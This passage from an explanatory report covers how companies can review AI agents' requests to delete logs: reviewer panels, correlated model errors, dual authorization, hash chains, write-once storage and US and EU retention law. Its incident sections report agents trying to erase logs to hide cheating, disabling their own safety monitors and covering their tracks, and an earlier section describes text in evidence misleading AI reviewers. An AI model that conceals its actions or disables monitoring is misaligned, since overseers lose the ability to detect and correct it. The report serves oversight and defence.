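The single-family panel also consisted entirely of compact models, while the mixed panels could include two leading ones. Some of the improvement from 21.0 to 0.3 per cent may therefore come from stronger models rather than variety. The 18.5 per cent figure has a similar problem, because it comes from a model reviewing its own request, which multi-party approval forbids. There is no comparison with one strong model that did not make the request. If such a reviewer had wrongly approved 1 per cent of unsafe changes, the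 rest of the panel would have added very little.

Five runs of the same scenario are also not independent tests. He and Yu account for this in their uncertainty interval of 0 to 0.8 per cent, but their method tends to understate uncertainty when there are almost no failures to resample. Even a perfect score on 120 separate unsafe scenarios would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5 per cent.

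The ambiguous scenarios may matter more than any of this. Like the agent's request to delete the access logs, they omit information a careful reviewer would need. He and Yu expect a cautious model to refuse or escalate such requests, but the 0.3 per cent figure does not measure how often the panel did.

The experiment also does not show that models review better than people, because it included no human reviewers and their delay was assumed rather than measured. It is still good evidence that a mixed panel can catch many context-dependent mistakes that fixed rules miss, at least when the panel has the evidence needed to recognise them.

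### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), who have no stake in He and Yu's system, measured how much models' errors overlap. Their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

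Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent models with the same individual error rates. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

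Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

The size of the overlap depends on the task:

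- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product descriptions, and found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.
- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems. The correlation between their patterns of right and wrong answers was 0.65 for the most similar pair and as low as 0.38 for others.

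None of these tasks involves approving an agent's action, so a company can't simply copy the numbers. But nearly all the correlations are higher than the 0 to 0.25 that would match the mixed panel's result in He and Yu's simulation. At a correlation of 0.5, the simulation predicts 0.8 per cent wrong approvals, which is still low, so shared errors alone don't refute He and Yu's result. The greater danger is that real requests are harder than the invented ones, so that each reviewer makes more mistakes.

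Results are mixed on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's panel was about level with the best model on one set of sentences (72.0 against 71.8 per cent correct) and did worse on another (77.7 against 84.2). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, beat every individual judge. Choosing the best model in advance is hard because it requires a set of cases with known answers.

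Majority votes also discard correct answers given by a minority of the panel. At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions on Colombian law, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If any refusal blocks the action, a single correct reviewer can stop a harmful one, but there will also be more wrong refusals. If two models each wrongly approve 10 per cent of harmful requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will approve about 6 per cent. That is better than one model alone, but far worse than the 1 per cent that two independent reviewers would both approve.

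Using models from different companies may not be enough to make reviewers independent. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small ones that anyone can download, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models also made many more mistakes. The three leading models together did better than a panel of eleven large and small models on general questions (93.3 against 91.5 per cent correct), but the larger panel did better on safety questions (71.3 against 68.0 per cent). So a company would have to test combinations on its own kind of request.

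### Text that misleads the reviewer

A model reads the proposal, the evidence and its instructions as text, and may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction. An attacker who can write to a log file or choose a file name could therefore influence the reviewers as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which text misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they advise against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee.

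He and Yu pass the proposal to the models as structured data, separate from the models' instructions. They argue that text written to mislead one model is less likely to mislead a different one, but accept that some risk remains. Their unsafe scenarios are operational mistakes, so the 0.3 per cent figure doesn't measure resistance to a deliberate attack. The design does limit the harm, since a misled reviewer can cast a bad vote but can't delete anything itself.

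### Dividing the work between people and models

The three main ways to use a panel of AI reviewers are to let it decide alone, to have it screen requests before people decide, and to show people its assessment only after they have formed their own. When the panel screens requests, people may review either those it refuses or those it approves.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the panel refuses 9 of those and 30 of the 990 harmless ones.

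| Arrangement | Requests that people see | Harmful requests among them | Harmful requests that no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI panel decides alone | 0 | 0 | 10, of which the panel approves 1 |
| People review what the panel refuses | 39 | 9 | 1, which the panel approves |
| People review what the panel approves | 961 | 1 | 9, which the panel refuses |
| People answer first, then see the panel's opinion | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

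The most direct evidence is for letting AI decide alone, though the largest test used a single classifier rather than a panel. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each command, stopped 89 per cent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

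Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about the consequences. They were also busy coding, which makes them a poor stand-in for a records officer whose job is to review deletions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test on ambiguous requests, where the classifier reportedly missed most of the risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when it lacks context about the user's systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

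OpenAI's figures support having an AI model screen actions and showing people only some of its refusals. The reviewer spared people nearly all the interruptions, and in OpenAI's own tests on artificial cases it refused 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent had gone too far, such as irreversible operations or unintended transfers of data. But the other 9.7 per cent would run without anyone seeing them. Such screening is therefore reasonable for frequent actions that the company can reverse, but a poor choice for erasing logs.

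A company could also send human reviewers every request on which the models disagree. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. The majority was wrong on about 251 of the other 681. Human reviewers would therefore have seen 90 per cent of the panel's mistakes, but only by reviewing 68 per cent of the items.

If people review what the panel approves, a harmful action goes through only if both the panel and the people miss it. But a good panel leaves very few harmful requests for people to find (1 in 961 in the example), and people who rarely find a problem tend to stop looking carefully. Planted test requests would therefore matter even more here than in an all-human process.

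The argument for having people answer before they see the model's opinion comes from the experiments with human pairs, in which second checkers sometimes did less work when they could see a reliable partner's answer. A model that is nearly always right could have the same effect. Anthropic's study had no group that judged first and then saw the classifier's opinion, but its two sets of independent answers can be combined. The classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Blocking a command whenever either one refused would have caught 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier caught alone.

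The gain was small because the testers missed most of the commands, including 110 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. But at their overall refusal rate, they would have missed about 100 of those 116 even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Anthropic's counts imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between the two sets of mistakes, far below the figures for pairs of leading models. If the testers had caught 90 per cent of the commands and the correlation had stayed the same, both would have missed only about 2 per cent. A human reviewer may therefore add more to an AI panel than another model would, provided the person reads the request.

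Anthropic's users seem to read some requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but a plan gives people more to judge than a single command does. For the access logs, the company could ask the records officer and the security analyst to judge the whole clean-up plan, including the list of files. They would record their answers before the page showed the models' verdicts. If the panel of models refused the plan, both people would then review it again.

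## Protecting logs and evidence from deletion by agents

If reviewers wrongly let an agent delete logs, they may never discover the mistake, whereas if they wrongly let it delete a customer database, somebody will miss the data and the logs will show who approved the deletion and what the agent did. Investigators would also lose their evidence about everything else the agent did in the period the logs covered, including actions nobody has questioned yet.

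### Why deleting logs is a special case

Nobody benefited from the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, but someone may benefit from deleting logs. In the full-disk example, the logs include entries for the agent's own account. An agent that learned in training to score well on finished tasks could score higher if the record of a forbidden shortcut disappeared.

The agent's operator, meaning the person or company that runs it, may have a stronger motive to delete logs. If the engineer who ordered the clean-up had also opened customer files without permission, the deletion would remove the proof, even if the agent had no information about what the engineer had done.

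The other controls in an approval system also depend on logs. A company uses the logs to check whether reviewers opened the file list, to add up an agent's small deletions over a week, and to score reviewers on planted requests.

Log deletions have three common explanations. Routine clean-up removes records that the company no longer has to keep, under an existing rule. An error removes records that the company meant to keep. For example, an agent might misread a policy to keep the last 90 days of logs as an instruction to delete them. Concealment removes records to hide the conduct they show.

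All three can produce the same command. To tell them apart, an investigator would check whether the clean-up rule existed before the request, whether the agent deleted more than the rule allowed, and whether the missing entries cover something the agent or its operator had reason to hide. This would need records stored elsewhere, such as the agent's instructions, written reasoning and tool calls. Reviewers can refuse the request without knowing the motive, because the leak investigators would lose the same evidence in all three cases.

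Checking agents more often doesn't make up for weak records. In October 2026 the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden published a model of an agent that can take an unauthorised action and then try to conceal it. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports their finding that more frequent audits can deter some violations but encourage more thorough concealment of the rest.

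The chance of discovering a violation is the chance of an audit times the chance that the evidence survives. If a hypothetical company audits half of an agent's tasks and the evidence survives 90 per cent of the time, it discovers 45 per cent of violations. If it raises audits to 80 per cent, but better concealment cuts the evidence's chance of survival to 50 per cent, it discovers only 40 per cent. If the agent couldn't tamper with the evidence, the chance of survival would stay at 90 per cent and the extra audits would raise discovery to 72 per cent. Gans and Holden's result is theoretical, and it applies only to agents that respond to the risk of an audit.

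### What investigators have observed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, says that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs available to its graders (the programs that score the tests) and monitors. OpenAI found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers.

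The phrase "little evidence" does not rule out some evidence. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), a Reuters story, says OpenAI did not respond when asked whether any attempts had been aimed at people.

OpenAI's admission that the attempts happened is credible because the company had little to gain from it. Its finding that they all failed is less reliable, because OpenAI could count only the attempts it found, and a successful erasure would leave less to find. The models described the attempts openly in their written reasoning, which makes the purpose unusually clear, but an investigator can't rely on every agent to write down its motive.

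In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the AI testing organisation METR, Rein (2026) thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and reasoning. In an OpenAI case he links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems.

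TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that two agents switched off or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs in October, and that OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

The evidence about motive is much less clear in a report that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, published on 1 October 2026. The firm examined OpenAI agents that seem to have started with ordinary research into public data and went on to probe government and other websites between March and September. The Straits Times headlined its article *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, but also reported that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

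The Indian Express' *How OpenAI's runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) describes another plausible explanation from the report, which suggests that limits on the agents' web access may have led them to look for workarounds through outside services. At least one of those services deletes every user's data after a few hours by default, so an agent could leave a gap in the record without meaning to hide anything, simply by choosing a service that worked. To judge intent, Asymmetric would want the models' transcripts and reasoning, their tool calls, the websites' internal logs and the outside services' records.

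Asymmetric had none of these. Its investigation took 48 hours and used only public data. No outside experts had confirmed the findings, according to Smalley (2026) in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research. For the organisations whose websites the agents visited, the missing records may matter more than the motive. Asymmetric could not rule out, from public information alone, that the agents had reached sensitive data.

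People can also destroy traces while repairing damage. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's security team rebuilt an overloaded internal server in early July. The rebuild cleared a message board that agents had set up there without permission, before the people in charge understood what it was. OpenAI doesn't report losing evidence this way, and its timeline includes a message from before the rebuild, so it must have had other records.

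Two weeks later, OpenAI's staff handled another set of traces more carefully. They found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside service, and they preserved the files as well as removing them from public view. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already noticed that two of the credentials had been stolen, and this helped the companies work out that they might be investigating the same attack. Any agent that cleans up after an incident should likewise have to copy the evidence before removing it.

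### Two-person rules for logs, backups and old disks

Control AU-9(5) in NIST's security catalogue requires two authorised individuals to approve the movement or deletion of audit information, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*. Each organisation decides whether the control covers moving, deleting or both, and which records it protects. Because the control refers to individuals, a panel of AI models could advise the two approvers but probably could not replace them.

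It makes sense for approval rules to cover moving logs as well as deleting them, because an agent that moves logs to a disk it controls can then delete them with one command. But requiring two approvals for every move would make it harder to keep a service running when a disk fills up at night. A company could approve in advance one destination where the agent can add files but not remove them, and require two approvals for moves to any other.

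The control repeats NIST's advice to rotate the duty to make collusion less likely. But replacements need to know what the person they relieve knows. If the records officer's turn passes to someone who doesn't know about investigations, that person could approve the deletion of evidence an investigation needs.

The control also lets organisations skip the two approvals when they must act immediately to protect public or environmental safety. This exception would cover a chemical plant whose safety controller is about to stop, but not a business that would lose an evening's sales. Even at the plant, moving the logs instead of deleting them would usually be enough.

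The catalogue has matching controls for other places the same evidence may be stored. CP-9(7) requires dual authorization for deleting or destroying backup information, and MP-6(7) requires it for wiping storage media such as disks and tapes. NIST expects the people involved to be qualified to judge whether the deletion or wiping follows the organisation's policies. It also notes that having a second person present when a disk is wiped protects against false claims that the wiping was done.

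If a company adopts only AU-9(5), its operations agent might need two approvals to delete the access logs but none to delete their backup or wipe an old disk that holds another copy. One policy should therefore cover every copy. NIST leaves all three controls out of its standard baselines, even the baseline for the most critical systems, so organisations usually have to choose to add them.

### Whether an agent's clean-up is an automatic process

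A US Defense Department security guide, which adapts NIST's controls for military software, requires dual authorization to move or delete audit information unless the action is part of an authorized automatic process. The exemption is sensible because servers create and discard logs all day, and two people can't approve each file. It also raises the question of whether an agent's clean-up job counts as an authorized automatic process.

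Read literally, the exemption for clean-up programs could also cover an agent, because the agent is software, the company has authorised it to look after the disks, and it runs without anybody pressing a button. But the exemption works for ordinary clean-up programs because people decided what to delete when they approved the rule, such as deleting each log file on its 366th day. An agent that looks for "large, old files" decides every time which files are large, old and unneeded, and nobody has reviewed that decision in advance.

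A practical test is whether a reviewer could work out beforehand exactly which files the job will delete on a given date. A reviewer can easily do this for the 366-day program but cannot do it for the agent, so the agent's request needs approval, even if it makes one every month.

Agents can still help build automatic processes. The operations agent could write the 366-day program, and two people could approve it once. The program would then run on a machine where the agent can't change the program, its schedule or the clock. It would also have to check for legal holds before each run so that it doesn't delete evidence that must be kept.

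### Protections that don't depend on reviewers

The simplest protection is to give the agent no permission to delete or change logs. It can still read them and add entries, but it has to ask the execution gate for anything else. This takes little effort and also prevents accidental deletions and changes. The protection fails if the agent can get broader rights, for instance because it administers the server that holds the logs. A company should therefore keep logs on systems that the agent doesn't manage.

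A second protection is a copy held by another party, such as a separate department or an outside log service. Each server sends that party its log entries as it creates them. If the agent, its operator or the storage engineer deletes the local logs, the copy survives, as long as none of them has administrator rights over the copy. The other party should have an alarm for when entries stop arriving, since the copy can't include entries the servers never sent.

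The company must also check that the copy is complete. In February 2026 OpenAI was trying to restore missing audit-log entries for customers, including records of new and deleted access keys and user accounts. Microsoft's Azure cloud could not supply detailed records of the database changes, and OpenAI's internal systems had kept only some of them. OpenAI went ahead with a partial recovery from other data. Trying to rebuild a week of logs from the second copy can reveal such a gap before the company needs the data.

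Write-once storage prevents records from being altered or erased before a set date. Amazon's storage service, S3, offers it as Object Lock. In the stricter of its two modes, not even the account owner can delete a locked file or shorten its lock. In the looser mode, users with a special permission can, so the company has to keep that permission away from the agent. A separate legal-hold setting protects a file until someone with the right permission removes the hold.

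Even the strict mode protects a record only after it arrives, and Amazon will delete locked files if the customer closes the account. The company should require several approvals to close the account or to destroy any encryption key needed to read the logs. It also has to choose the lock's end date carefully, because nobody can move it earlier once it is set.

### How a hash chain reveals a deletion

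A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. Schrock's ordered approvals use the same idea. The usual formula is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the code stored with entry i, and the function combines the previous code with the full text of the new entry. SHA-256 codes are too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a toy formula. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number of the opened file, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an arbitrary code of 100.

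| Entry | Event | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The storage engineer opens file 412 | 7 × 100 + 412 = 1,112 | 112 |
| 2 | The agent opens file 735 | 7 × 112 + 735 = 1,519 | 519 |
| 3 | The security analyst opens file 268 | 7 × 519 + 268 = 3,901 | 901 |

Suppose somebody deletes entry 2. An auditor who checks the chain then calculates entry 3's code from entry 1's and gets 7 × 112 + 268 = 1,052, which gives 052. The stored code is 901, so the auditor knows something has changed. But the chain can't prevent the deletion or restore what entry 2 contained.

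Whoever deleted entry 2 could also replace 901 with 052, and the shortened chain would pass the check. Deleting entry 3 is easier, because the first two entries remain a valid chain. SHA-256 doesn't prevent either change, since anyone who can write to the log can calculate new codes. The usual remedy is to send the latest code to another party at short intervals. If that party holds 901, neither change will pass. Entries that arrive after the last code was sent aren't protected, so a company that sends a code every minute could lose up to a minute of history without noticing.

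Hash chains also allow for approved deletions. If the company deletes entries 1 and 2 when their retention period ends, it keeps the code 519 in the record of the deletion, and an auditor can still check entry 3 against it.

None of this shows that the entries were true when the system wrote them. If the agent writes its own log, even a perfect chain will preserve any false entries the agent wrote. The execution gate and the storage system should write the entries about the agent's actions instead.

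### Retention schedules and legal holds

A retention schedule lists how long an organisation keeps each kind of record. The periods come from law, contracts and the organisation's own needs. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card payments to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. If the company in the example takes card payments and the logs cover the systems involved, deleting the latest 90 days would remove almost exactly the logs that it must keep ready for immediate analysis.

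A legal hold overrides the schedule. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be weeks before its lawyers send a hold notice. A leak of customer records often leads to lawsuits and questions from regulators, so the company may have to keep the access logs even though the storage engineer has heard nothing. This is another reason reviewers should ask the legal team and not just search their own email for a notice.

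### What US law says about destroyed records

18 U.S.C. 1519 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy, alter or conceal a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have begun, because the statute also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" one. When an agent deletes the record, its operator and the approvers can go to prison if they had that intent. A security analyst who knew about a leak and approved deleting the logs to protect a colleague might have it, but one who honestly thought the logs were useless would not.

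Deleting records under an existing schedule offers some legal protection, though less if people suddenly start following the schedule closely. As US regulators began to look into the energy company Enron in 2001, managers at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, reminded staff of the firm's document policy, and staff shredded large quantities of paper. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions hadn't required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The court accepted that companies commonly have such policies, partly to keep information from others, and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them. The case concerned an older statute, and Congress passed section 1519 after the scandal.

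In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the information is lost as a result and can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to repair that harm. The court can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

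The rule has no special provision for agents. If the operations agent deleted the logs on its own initiative, the other side might struggle to prove that the company intended it, but could more easily argue that a company expecting a lawsuit should have revoked the agent's permission to delete them. The committee that drafted the current rule in 2015 noted that courts should consider whether a loss came from the routine, good-faith operation of a system, but that a party may have to interrupt that routine when a lawsuit is likely. A complete second copy avoids most of this argument, because the rule doesn't apply if the company can replace what it lost.

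Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers and dealers to keep many business records, including communications, for three or six years. It used to require write-once storage for electronic records, but since a 2023 amendment, firms may instead use a system that can recreate the original record and that logs every change and deletion, with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible. An agent at a brokerage could therefore delete such a record early only if the system could still recreate it. Server access logs often fall outside the rule, but reviewers at a brokerage need to know which of the files proposed for deletion it covers.

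### European rules on keeping and deleting

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify who carried out the two checks described earlier.

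After the Digital Omnibus, these duties start in December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that only cleans up a company's disks is unlikely to count as high-risk, but it may have access to the logs of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The six-month minimum would apply to those logs.

Privacy law can require an organisation to delete logs. Access logs usually contain personal data, because they show what named employees did and sometimes which customer's file they opened. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from keeping data that identifies people longer than they need it, and in some circumstances it lets people ask for their data to be deleted. A reviewer who refuses every deletion can therefore put the organisation in breach of the law.

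This conflict is limited because the right to deletion does not apply where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The GDPR also requires an organisation to document personal data breaches so that a regulator can check how it responded, and the access logs would help document the leak. These exceptions cover only necessary data, so if the leak involved two servers, they may not justify keeping the logs from 50 others.

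A company that locks personal data in write-once storage for ten years can't delete it after one. The lock should end when the retention period does, and a legal hold can extend it for the records that need it. The company can also log a code number instead of each person's name and store the list that matches numbers to names separately. Deleting a name from that list makes the log entries much harder to connect with that person, without breaking the hash chain.

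### When the answer is no, whatever the vote

Most of these rules leave nothing for a panel to decide. Three people can't vote away a legal hold, so the gate should check for one before it asks anybody. It should refuse to delete logs, without a vote, if any of these conditions holds:

- A legal hold or an open investigation covers any of the files.
- The retention period of any file has not ended.
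- Somebody is reviewing the conduct of the agent, its operator or a listed approver, and the files could be relevant.
- The gate can't reach the register of holds, or the register's last update is too old.
- The files include the approval system's own records.

The request in the full-disk example fails the first condition, so the company should refuse it even if the storage engineer, the security analyst and seven AI models all approved it.

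The leak investigation may be confidential, and one of the reviewers may be a suspect, so the legal team can enter only the affected servers and dates in the register. That is enough for the gate to allow or refuse a deletion. The gate should give the same refusal message, "records rules do not allow this deletion", whether the reason is a legal hold or an unfinished retention period, so that a refusal doesn't reveal an investigation.

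If privacy law seems to require deleting a record that is under a hold, lawyers have to resolve the conflict because a panel of engineers has no authority to do so.

Refusing the deletion costs little here because the agent can move the logs instead. Archiving 900 gigabytes at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, for example, costs $18 a month, not much more than the $10 of reviewers' time needed for two quick approvals. The agent copies the files to a write-once archive, and a separate program frees the disk space only after the archive software confirms that the copies match.

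### Approving the deletion later

Suppose the investigation ends 14 months later and the legal team lifts the hold. The company keeps access logs for 12 months, so it no longer needs these logs, and privacy law gives it a reason to delete them. The 366-day program skipped them while the hold applied, so the agent finds them in the archive and proposes to delete them.

The records officer has to approve, because nobody else on the panel is responsible for knowing about holds. The second approval should come from someone who neither gave the agent its task nor was involved in the leak. If the storage engineer is responsible for the agent, that leaves the security analyst. With only two people able to approve, each needs a deputy. Neither approver should see the other's answer before giving their own.

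The approval page draws its facts from the archive and the register, and shows the agent's own argument last.

| What the reviewers see | In this request |
|---|---|
| Result of a trial run | 90 files erased, no other changes |
| What the files cover | 90 days of access by 214 accounts, including the agent's |
| End of the retention period | Two months ago |
| Legal hold | Lifted yesterday, with the name of the lawyer who lifted it |
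| Other copies | One at an outside log service, which deletes it in 30 days |
| Earlier requests for these files | One, refused 14 months ago under the records rules |

The records officer should call the lawyer named on the page, because a mistaken entry in the register would mislead anyone who relies on it. The security analyst can check whether anyone has used the files recently and whether the agent's account appears in any other open case. Because the log service has a copy, they have 30 days to correct a mistake.

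After the deletion, the company keeps a short record containing the exact command, the list of files with a hash of each, the last code in their hash chain, the policy in force, both signed approvals with reasons, the answer from the register, and the storage system's confirmation that it erased the files. If another copy of a file turns up in a lawsuit, the company can use the hashes to check whether it is genuine. The record can leave out the 214 account names. It goes into write-once storage under its own retention period, and the agent has no permission to delete it.
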